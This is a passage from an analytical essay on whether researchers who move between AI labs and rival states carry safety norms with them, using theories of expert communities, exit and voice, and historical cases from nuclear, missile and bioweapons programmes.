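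The political scientist Peter Haas focused on a group smaller than a profession, the epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a practical project that they pursue together. Keynesians, for example, might be an epistemic community within the economics profession. By the same reasoning, AI researchers as a whole would not qualify, but a group of them might if its members believe that advanced models could deceive their developers, agree on how to test for this, and want every lab to run the tests.

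Such a community gains influence when decision-makers are uncertain, often after a shock, and turn to it for advice. It keeps that influence by getting members into key posts. Haas was writing about governments, and a chief executive whose AI model has just misbehaved is in a different position from a minister dealing with ozone depletion. But both may need advice about the danger, and that advice will depend on whom they have hired.

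This theory gives the clearest reason to expect a mover to stay careful. Haas writes that the community's ties give members moral support for beliefs that may be marginal where they work, and make those beliefs harder to recant. This support comes from friends at other institutions, so it can outlast a change of employer. Ideas can also cross borders without anyone emigrating, through conferences, journals and joint research, as they did at the Pugwash meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. China's travel-approval requirements for AI staff would damage safety norms more under this theory than under any other considered here, because they cut people off from the network that sustains those norms.

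*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that calls the AI safety field an epistemic community and describes the forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions that hold it together. The ethnography also warns of a monoculture, and a close network can spread a mistaken belief about risk as easily as a sound one. Members of an epistemic community need not agree on everything. Adler (1992) found that the American arms control experts whose ideas were the starting point for the treaty regime limiting missile defences were several factions with some common ground against their rivals.

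The theory's record is harder to judge. According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), most research on epistemic communities looks at groups of scientists in single cases. Scholars may also be more likely to study groups that got their way. Haas concedes that power limits what experts can achieve. One of the studies he introduces, on the economists who helped plan the post-war economy, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from "the political whirl". Advanced AI is now a political issue in both Washington and Beijing.

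### Leaving or objecting

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) started from the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained, and they could rely on public money. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". When the most demanding members leave first, exit can weaken voice and let an organisation decline with little pressure to improve.

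A well-funded AI lab resembles the railway in this respect. If a tester resigns over a rushed release, the lab may barely notice the loss of output, and one fewer person will object to the next one. Yet the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. A state that imposes an exit ban or ties a visa to one employer keeps critics inside the lab but removes their threat to leave. A poaching offer restores that threat, though critics quite often take the offer.

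Leaving a lab may accomplish something if it sends a signal. Directors, journalists or regulators who cannot see inside the lab learn that someone who could was worried enough to leave. But competitors also receive the signal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a dangerous ability in its own system. The warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the lab is well advanced, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects. A rival may respond by speeding up.

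Ding's model concerns labs that warn about their own work. Extending it to people who resign requires some care, but it suggests that their warnings may make a rival speed up more often. Suppose 60% of labs with evidence of a dangerous ability are well advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that the warning comes from an advanced lab is above 50%. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If the reward for warning is modest, advanced labs make up exactly 50% of those that warn, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all. An employee who quits has less stake in the lab's lead. If staff at both kinds of lab were equally likely to resign with a warning, 60% of such warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would speed up every time.

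This concern is weaker for two reasons. Many departing employees own shares in the lab, so they have some of the same reasons to stay silent. Ding also shows that when a lab gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though they provoke rivals, because the lab would not issue them otherwise. A researcher who makes a personal sacrifice by resigning and gains nothing else from speaking out may be in a similar position. This argument is weaker if the warning also brings the researcher fame or a better job. A resignation letter without evidence also verifies nothing, so it may give defenders nothing to act on while competitors still draw conclusions from it.

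### Two labs and one norm

A move could change what labs do even if nobody's beliefs change. In a hypothetical example, Lab A and Lab B each have 100 staff. At A, 60 insist on testing every model for dangerous abilities before release, and at B, 20 do. If 25 of A's 60 supporters move to B, support falls to 35 of 75 staff (47%) at A and rises to 45 of 125 (36%) at B.

If the norm needs a majority to hold, it held at A before the move and now holds nowhere, although the same 80 of the 200 people still support testing. The result depends on who left. If the 25 had been a cross-section of A's staff, with 15 supporters among them, A would still have 45 supporters out of 75 and the norm would have survived there.

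The majority rule is also lopsided, because supporters who move from A to B can end the norm at A but cannot establish it at B. A loses its majority once 20 supporters have left. Even if all 60 moved, B would have 80 supporters and 80 others, which is exactly half and not a majority.

A majority is only one possible requirement, however. Staff rarely vote on releases, and a determined minority may be enough to set practice if the rest have no strong view. The effect of the same 25 moves changes with the share of staff that the norm needs:

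| Share of staff needed | Norm holds before the moves | Norm holds after the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | At both labs | At both labs |
| 21% to 36% | At A only | At both labs |
| 37% to 46% | At A only | At A only |
| 47% to 60% | At A only | Nowhere |
| More than 60% | Nowhere | Nowhere |

If 30% is enough to sustain the norm, the same departure that ended it under majority rule spreads it to a second lab, and the first lab keeps it too. Arguments about whether careful people should stay at a careless lab or leave for a better one often seem to depend on an unstated guess about this number.

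The table assumes that movers keep their convictions. Studies of migrants give some reason to fear that some would adopt the habits of their new colleagues instead. If 15 of the 25 did so, B would have only 30 supporters among 125 staff, or 24%, too few to reach a threshold of 30%.

Headcounts may be the wrong measure. Suppose ten specialists at A run the dangerous-capability tests and no model is released without their approval. If eight of them are among the 25 who leave, A's testing could collapse even though nearly half of its staff still support it. B would gain eight people who know how to run the tests, and they would be enough to change its practice, but only if B gave them the authority to stop a release.

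### Observations that would tell the theories apart

It would be useful to compare two people who leave the same lab for the same rival and are equally valuable to the rival as engineers, but only one of whom ran safety tests. The race model implies that the two moves have the same effect on how long either lab tests its models, unless the tester makes testing cheaper. If only the tester's move changed practice, that would support the theories in which people bring norms with them.

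Hires from outside the race make it easier to separate the effect of competition from the effect of norms that researchers carry between labs. When the second-best lab recruits a brilliant professor, the leading lab loses nobody and its staff's views don't change. If labs can see each other's capabilities and the race is decisive, the leading lab would still be expected to shorten its safety tests because its lead has shrunk, which theories about norms carried by researchers don't predict.

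Professional training and epistemic communities are harder to distinguish because both predict that a mover stays careful, but their predictions differ once contact stops. Habits learned in graduate school should survive a travel restriction for years, while a norm that depends on a network should fade when its members can no longer meet. Researchers might be able to test this by comparing people at the same Chinese lab who are and aren't allowed to travel, if they could get the data and account for officials restricting the most valuable people. A change in the evidence would also be informative, because Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if events undermine their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an interest group would keep campaigning.

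Evidence for the exit and voice model would come from the lab that someone has left. Its internal records would show whether objections to releases fell after the departure, and whether they fell by more than the departed critic's share because the remaining supporters also went quiet. Comparing public resignations with silent ones would help isolate the effect of alerting outsiders. If leaving works that way, tests at the old lab should get longer after a public resignation but not after a silent one. If Ding's mechanism applies, rivals should also speed up after a public resignation.

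If a norm depends on how many people support it, as in the two-lab example, a lab can lose supporters one by one with little visible effect until their number falls below the threshold and safety practice declines quite suddenly. Practice should instead change when the person who signs off on releases leaves, however many supporters remain, if the norm depends on that person's authority.

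## Historical cases: physicists, rocket engineers and biologists

Scientists have moved between rival states since the 1930s, and historians know the outcomes of many of those moves. Some scientists mainly brought skill to their new country, while others brought caution or information about their former employer's work.

### Refugees and the atomic bomb

After 1933 the Nazis drove Jewish physicists out of German universities, and others later fled Italy and occupied Europe. Many of these refugees joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum calls the proportion of refugees among the project's most famous names "startling". Hans Bethe, a refugee who ran the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, said his division could not have done without the team Britain sent. According to Los Alamos National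 Laboratory, that team included Otto Frisch, whose group first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, and Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who passed detailed information to the Soviet Union.

A few refugees also led the scientists' protests against using the bomb. In June 1945 *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, urged the government to demonstrate the weapon on a desert or barren island first. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons and start an arms race. It thought other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over four years later, with help from Fuchs. The committee also expected secrecy to fail in peacetime, partly because the project's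 scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work.

In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues sent President Truman *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They accepted that the bomb might be an effective way to end the war, but asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signers had feared a German bomb, and Germany's defeat had removed that reason for building one.

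A few refugees seem to have started the protest, and colleagues who were mostly not refugees joined it, so having fled a dictatorship probably does not explain most signers' caution. The Nuclear Museum's list of refugees involved in the project includes three of the Chicago committee's seven members: Szilard, the chairman James Franck, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report. It includes only two of the petition's 70 signers, Szilard and Eugene Wigner. The list probably misses some lesser-known refugees, though hardly enough to change this conclusion.

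The workplace probably also mattered. By the summer of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, so its staff had time to discuss how the government should use it. Los Alamos was still rushing to complete the bomb, and its director, Robert Oppenheimer, discouraged the petition there. Not all the refugees were cautious, either. Edward Teller, who is on the same list, later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

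The protest did not change the decision. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. Twenty of the signers were junior scientists or research assistants. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation. In Haas's theory, an expert group's influence depends on having members in key posts, and the Chicago scientists had hardly anyone in them.

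### Rotblat's exit and the Pugwash conferences

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, objected by leaving. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but he stayed another nine months. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave when he learned Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The writer knew of no other scientist who left Los Alamos for that reason.

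Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed on the bomb project. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives, while others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice. The laboratory lost a critic whose objections his colleagues never heard, and work on the bomb continued.

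Rotblat's departure had no measurable effect in 1945. Its main consequence came twelve years later, when he helped to organise the first Pugwash conference, named after the Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted it. The conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, officially as individuals, to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

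Many people credit Pugwash with shaping arms control treaties. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* states that the Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds a fairly strong case that Pugwash influenced that treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, partly because people involved in the negotiations credited the conferences. In a 1972 report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, credited Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements, according to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

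Millionshchikov had a motive to exaggerate. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe his report as an attempt to justify continued support from the Soviet government. Participants who credited Pugwash may have been more reliable, but they too were judging the importance of meetings that they or their friends had attended.

The ABM Treaty is the best test. It limited the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous because a country facing them would build more warheads to overwhelm them. They also thought the defences would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, since it would then have to stop only the warheads that survived its attack.

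In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines whether the Americans persuaded Soviet scientists of this argument, and whether those scientists then changed their government's policy. The evidence for persuasion is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but had become sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him before and after credited the meetings for the change. Soviet scientists could also have read the argument in American journals, but the writers there made it from the standpoint of American interests.

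The evidence that this changed Soviet policy is much weaker. Soviet participants had access to top leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, but few records show them using it to argue against missile defence. The leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials, and they wanted an agreement for its own sake. They may also have decided that the defences would not work, in which case they lost little by giving them up. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists were crucial and that the leaders would have signed without them.

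The Pugwash conferences show that caution can spread between hostile countries without anyone emigrating, at least among scientists. This took repeated meetings, which the Soviet government allowed partly because it hoped to use them for propaganda. Chinese officials might likewise approve an AI researcher's trip if they saw some advantage in it for themselves.

The historian Benjamin Wilson questions whether American arms controllers were a restraining influence. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that the scientists who promoted strategic stability, the condition in which neither side would strike first, represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors. They dismissed disarmament as unrealistic and consistently called for more weapons research. On this view, the Americans at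 Pugwash were spreading a doctrine that also suited their employers. Japanese members, by contrast, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

The Americans could still be right despite their interest in the matter, since the two dangers they described did not depend on who paid them. But given Wilson's evidence, historians should be more hesitant to treat the spread of an expert doctrine as the spread of caution. The treaty limited how many defences each side could deploy, but research on ground-based systems continued.

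### Rocket engineers as spoils of war

In 1945 the victorious powers competed for the German engineers who had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Each wanted to gain the engineers' expertise and keep it from the others. Schumm, writing for History.com, reports that the United States brought over roughly 1,600 German scientists under Operation Paperclip. Truman approved the operation on condition that it exclude members and active supporters of the Nazi party.

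American officials evaded that condition by forging dossiers and suppressing evidence about recruits, according to The Scientist's *In The Name Of Scientific Gain, We Whitewashed Nazi Scientists*. Wernher von Braun, the leader of the rocket team, had belonged to the Nazi Party and the SS, and concentration camp prisoners had built his missiles in an underground factory where thousands died. The historian Brian Crim's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*, published by Library of Social Science, finds that the best early reports described the engineers' duplicity and ideology with remarkable accuracy, so the officials could not claim ignorance.

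The Soviet Union took German experts without asking for their consent. In May 1946, Stalin signed a secret decision to move missile work and the German experts to Russia, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The secret police code-named the operation Osoaviakhim. On 22 October 1946, the Red Army put close to 7,000 people, including families, on 92 trains, according to the foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by Albring, one of the Germans.

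The two countries then used the Germans very differently. The Soviet authorities kept them in guarded settlements, took their drawings and designs, and sent nearly all of them home during the 1950s. Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev built the missiles. The United States gave von Braun's team authority over major programmes, and Crim argues that the team recreated its wartime research centre there. If he is right, the Germans' way of working spread much more in the United States, where they had authority, than in the Soviet Union, where they had none. This fits the idea that a newcomer's authority matters more than the number of people who share the newcomer's habits, but the two programmes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

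Paperclip also shows how a state can weaken its own standards to recruit. Truman's rule failed largely because the officials who wanted the engineers also prepared the files that determined whether they were eligible. The National Archives hold more than 1,500 of these dossiers. A government vetting AI researchers could make the same mistake if it let the agency that wants to hire someone write that person's security assessment.

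### How much Qian Xuesen's loss mattered

Qian Xuesen moved from China to the United States in 1935, became a leading rocket theorist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he travelled to Germany as an adviser to the American air force and questioned Wernher von Braun. In 1950, when von Braun was working for the US Army, the government withdrew Qian's security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied.

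Unable to continue his work, Qian prepared to return to China. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks, and confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. The government wanted to deport him as a Communist but also to keep him in the country until his knowledge was out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

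In China, Qian became the first head of the Fifth Academy, the missile research organisation that the government founded in 1956. Ten years later the country launched a missile that carried a live nuclear warhead to its target. Soviet aid and the work of other engineers also contributed to that missile. From 1957 the Soviet Union supplied R-2 missiles, an improved version of the V-2, together with drawings and advisers. Chinese engineers launched their own copy in November 1960, a few months after the advisers had gone home. Like Qian, other engineers had returned from the West, including Ren Xinmin from the University of Michigan and Tu Shou'e from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

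Qian probably mattered more once Soviet help ended. China's missile programme had few experienced engineers and needed someone who could train new ones, decide which problems to tackle first and persuade political leaders to pay for the work. China would almost certainly have built missiles without him, though probably later, and nobody can say by how many years. The American programme had von Braun's team and many other specialists, so his departure harmed the leader, in the race model's terms, much less than it helped the runner-up.

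Detaining Qian may have been the worst choice the American government could have made. Five years of detention reduced the value of any secrets he knew, but he kept his skill as a theorist. During that time he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on control systems, which are central to guiding missiles. Detention also gave him good reason to resent the United States. A state that imposes an exit ban on an AI researcher takes a similar risk if it ever has to lift the ban.

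Moving may also have made Qian a less cautious scientist. In June 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, he wrote in a Chinese newspaper that sunlight could in theory support grain harvests many times larger than farmers were getting. Local officials were reporting impossible harvests at the time, and a catastrophic famine followed. Qian did not cause the famine, and one article is weak evidence of how cautious he was in general. But despite his twenty years in American science, he lent his reputation to dangerous and unrealistic political claims.

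### Paying weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, other governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The centre did not forbid former weapons scientists to leave, but gave them a reason to stay by paying them to do civilian research.

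Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to find out whether such grants worked. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, gives the main results:

| Respondents | Would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea |
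|---|---|
| All | 21% |
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had not applied, or had applied without success | 25% |

These figures are slightly inconsistent, and the summary does not explain why. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, so the two groups should average about 18.5%, not 21%. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) puts the overall share at one-fifth, which does not resolve the discrepancy.

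Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap of 13 percentage points is too large to be sampling error. With about 300 in each group, the 95% interval would run from roughly 7 to 19 points, or somewhat wider because the respondents came from only 20 institutes. But the grants may not have caused the gap. Western funders probably favoured scientists with better records and more foreign contacts, who had less reason to consider North Korea anyway. Comparing grant holders with the 12% of respondents who had applied and failed would have reduced this problem, because both groups had wanted Western money, but the lecture summary combines the unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied.

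The survey also missed some of the most important people, the nuclear weapons scientists at the institutes of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, because the ministry refused access. Participants with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. The State Department paid for the study through its ISTC programme to evaluate the effect of its own support for Russian science.

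Far fewer scientists went than the survey might suggest. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The grants may have helped, and many respondents who would "consider" moving to Iran might never have done so. The main loss of skill was to ordinary jobs inside Russia, which hurt Russian science but probably made everyone safer.

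The scientists' own norms may have restrained them too. Most felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and a majority favoured controls on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad. Yet a fifth would consider a move that most of their colleagues might have condemned. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* warned that Russia might withdraw from the ISTC. Russia later did, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

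### The defector who exposed Biopreparat

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a research institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he contacted the British embassy in Paris, and British intelligence took him to England. There he described a programme that employed many thousands of people and whose work included developing antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria.

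The Soviet biological weapons programme breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Millionshchikov credited Pugwash that year with six agreements, including the convention, and within about two years his government had set up Biopreparat. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, so whatever influence the scientists had on the treaty did little to make their government obey it.

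Western governments already suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax had killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible. Pasechnik had worked inside the programme and could provide details that were missing from satellite photographs and medical reports. Britain valued this information far more than his skill as a microbiologist, though it valued that too.

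However, learning about a breach does not end it. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, but did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. When their experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts concealed as much as they could. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop, though some Western officials doubted that Russia's military laboratories fully complied.

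Rotblat moved between allies who both wanted his silence, whereas Pasechnik gave his account to a rival government that had strong reasons to use it. Even so, that government chose how much the public would learn and when. If an AI researcher defected with evidence of reckless testing, the receiving state might care more about the old lab's methods than about its safety record.

### He Jiankui and the norm he knew

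The biophysicist He Jiankui earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and did further research at Stanford. He returned to China in 2012 to run a laboratory at a university in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the girls from catching it from their father.

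He Jiankui knew about the norm he broke. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had declared that it would be irresponsible to make genetically edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He attended conferences where experts discussed these issues, and when news of the births broke he published draft ethical principles for such work in a journal, which later retracted the paper. A Shenzhen court found that he had forged ethics approval documents, which suggests that he knew reviewers would have objected.

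Chinese guidelines had prohibited anyone from implanting such embryos since 2003, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He within a day of his announcement, so the case was not simply a clash between American and Chinese norms. Several American scientists had known about his plans in advance. Some advised him against the experiment, but none alerted the public. His foreign contacts passed on the norm but did not enforce it.

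The countries differed mainly in how hard the experiment was to carry out. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. China's guidelines carried no specific criminal penalty, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. An AI lab would likewise be unwise to rely, without checks, on the good safety habits a recruit learned abroad.

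### Applying the cases to AI

He Jiankui's case shows that foreign training doesn't guarantee good conduct, and Pasechnik's shows that a defector can bring a rival more than technical skill. Neither case shows how often returnees break norms or defectors expose breaches. To estimate that, a historian would have to count everyone who made a similar move and find out what each of them did.

Even a crude count suggests that the people in these stories were exceptions, remembered because they did something unusual. The Nuclear Museum's list of refugees on the Manhattan Project has 39 names, including some spouses and children. Five of those people served on the Franck committee, signed Szilard's petition or left the project as Rotblat did. Biopreparat employed many thousands of people, and only a handful are known to have taken its secrets abroad. Thousands of other biologists have returned to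 China from American universities without creating a gene-edited baby, and they have received little attention.

Historians also tend to choose cases because they already know the outcome was important. Rani picked Pugwash as a possible big success, to see how much unofficial diplomacy could achieve at its best. That is a sensible way to study how influence works, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the effect of a typical conference. Kraft (2018) writes that historians still know remarkably little about what groups like Pugwash achieved.

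The comparison with AI is weakest in who employs the scientists. Those in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet missile programme and Biopreparat all worked for a state, which decided what to build and whether to use it. Szilard could address his petition to President Truman, who alone had the power to grant it. A researcher at a frontier lab who wants a release delayed has to persuade a company that sells the model and has investors and competitors. A president who wants to beat China might prefer the release to go ahead.

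Private employment also makes leaving much easier. Rotblat had no rival bomb project in America to join, and Pasechnik had to leave his country to get away from Biopreparat. An AI researcher in San Francisco can resign and start at a competitor within days, perhaps with a large rise in pay. Moves are therefore more common than they were among weapons scientists, and each one is a weaker sign of alarm than a senior official's defection from a secret weapons programme to a rival state, because the researcher may have moved for money.

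AI experts can also have a financial interest in what they say about risk. The arms controllers Wilson describes often hid their work for weapons makers, whereas AI lab staff are openly paid by the companies whose products they assess. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) applies Wilson's book to AI and suggests that companies could define words such as "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as Cold War experts did with "stability". He wants independent evaluators with secure jobs outside the industry, and admits that he and other independent scientists also have a financial interest in that proposal.

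AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much outsiders can observe. Governments rarely use nuclear weapons, so Cold War officials had to rely heavily on experts' forecasts of what might happen. Companies have already deployed AI widely, so outsiders can test many of its effects. The public lacked this kind of evidence in 1945, and still lacks it for models that labs have not released.

A defector from an AI lab would also have less to expose than Pasechnik, who revealed that his government had breached a treaty. AI labs write most of their safety promises themselves, so an employee who showed that a lab had skipped a test might embarrass it, but the lab could respond by removing the test from its policy.

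The ISTC's approach would be the hardest to copy. Its modest grants could compete because Russian salaries had collapsed, whereas frontier labs pay some of the highest salaries in the world.

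## Natural experiments on what migrants carry with them

Natural experiments show more about what migrants usually bring with them than famous cases like Qian's, which show what a few unusual people did. This holds only if the event that moved people was unrelated to the outcome being studied. Economists have used natural experiments many times to study skill, but much less often to study norms.

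### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the retirement of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. It eventually dismissed 93 of the 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured how much American chemistry gained from their arrival.

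Moser and colleagues compared patenting across fields of research. They could not simply count American patents before and after 1933, because American chemistry was growing anyway, or compare cities with many and few immigrants, because immigrants may choose places that are already inventive. German and Austrian academic chemists held American patents in 166 of the Patent Office's technology classes. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. The study counted only patents by American inventors and excluded the émigrés' own.

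In the émigrés' fields, patents by American inventors rose by 138 per class per year, from 149.3 before the dismissals to 287.3 afterwards. In the comparison fields, they rose by about 30, from 218.4 to 248.6. If the émigrés' fields would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the émigrés' arrival accounts for the difference of about 108 patents per class per year. Adjusting for the age of each field, foreign inventors' patents in it and firms' agreements to pool patents reduces this estimate to 75.4, which is 31% of the comparison group's average of 240.9.

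The result depends on the assumption that the two groups of fields would have grown alike without the émigrés. The adjusted gap between the groups supports this assumption, since it was close to zero before 1933, opened only afterwards, and was larger in fields where the émigrés patented more. But when the economists let each field follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant, although they were still jointly significant.

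The émigrés might also have picked American fields that were about to boom, so the economists used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had little reason to think about American prospects. Those fields gained 57.8 patents a year relative to the others and were 33.9 percentage points more likely to become émigré fields. If they gained only because émigrés brought their work to America, the effect per émigré field is 57.8 divided by 0.339, or about 170 patents a year, a 71% increase.

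The higher figure fits historical accounts in which antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. If émigrés ended up in weaker fields, a simple comparison would understate their effect. The two estimates, 31% and 71%, are also far apart, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its existence.

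The most useful result for studying norms is that the growth in invention came from people new to the émigrés' fields. Americans who already held patents in those fields did not become more productive. About 58 more inventors entered each émigré field per year than would otherwise have, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

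If safety practice spreads the same way, a careful recruit will have little influence on established colleagues and more on the graduates the lab hires next. The chemists' effect did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, so comparing a lab's tests six months before and after a hire could easily miss a similar effect.

### When skill arrives or leaves and output does not follow

Skilled newcomers don't always raise output. When Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after 1991, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, and some moved to other fields. Moser and colleagues cite the economists Borjas and Doran for this finding, who suggest that the two groups competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Patents aren't rationed in that way, but a frontier lab has limited computing power in a given month, so a brilliant recruit's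 experiments may partly displace those of colleagues.

Fabian Waldinger, who co-wrote the chemistry study, has also examined the German departments that lost staff. Their research output fell sharply and stayed low, but the scientists who remained published about as much as before. The damage came through weaker hiring in later years, and doctoral students also did worse. When a safety researcher resigns, Hirschman's theory suggests looking for silence among the critics who stay. Waldinger's results suggest also looking at whom the lab can recruit afterwards.

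For AI, the closest evidence on skill comes from Li and colleagues, who studied moves between firms. Companies whose position in the AI hiring network improved sharply later gained value relative to matched companies that had been on a similar path. This evidence is weaker than the chemistry result because no outside event caused the improvement, and a company with good prospects could attract both researchers and investors.

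### Do restrictions keep the work at home?

A tighter cap on H-1B visas took effect in 2004. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) compares American multinationals that had depended heavily on H-1B workers with those that had depended on them less. After the cap, the dependent firms increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than the others, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). India, China and Canada accounted for much of the increase.

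Glennon's other comparison is closer to a true experiment. In 2007 and 2008 employers requested more visas than were available, so the government held lotteries, and luck helped decide how many workers each firm got. Firms that fell further short of the number they wanted hired more people abroad. The 2020 summary put the effect at about 0.3 foreign jobs for each unfilled H-1B position. The current version of Glennon's paper, published in *Management Science* in 2024, raises the estimate to 0.4 for the average multinational and 0.9 for the most globalised ones.

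A visa refusal probably moves a job abroad more often at Google than at a start-up with one office in San Francisco. The figure of 0.4 supports the claim that restrictions move work out of the country, but Glennon counted jobs and did not track the people refused visas. A firm that cannot bring in a researcher from Beijing may hire a different one in Vancouver, and the first may join a Chinese lab.

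Governments can also discourage researchers without refusing them visas. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, examines the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2015 to 2021, comparing scientists who had worked with partners in China with scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere.

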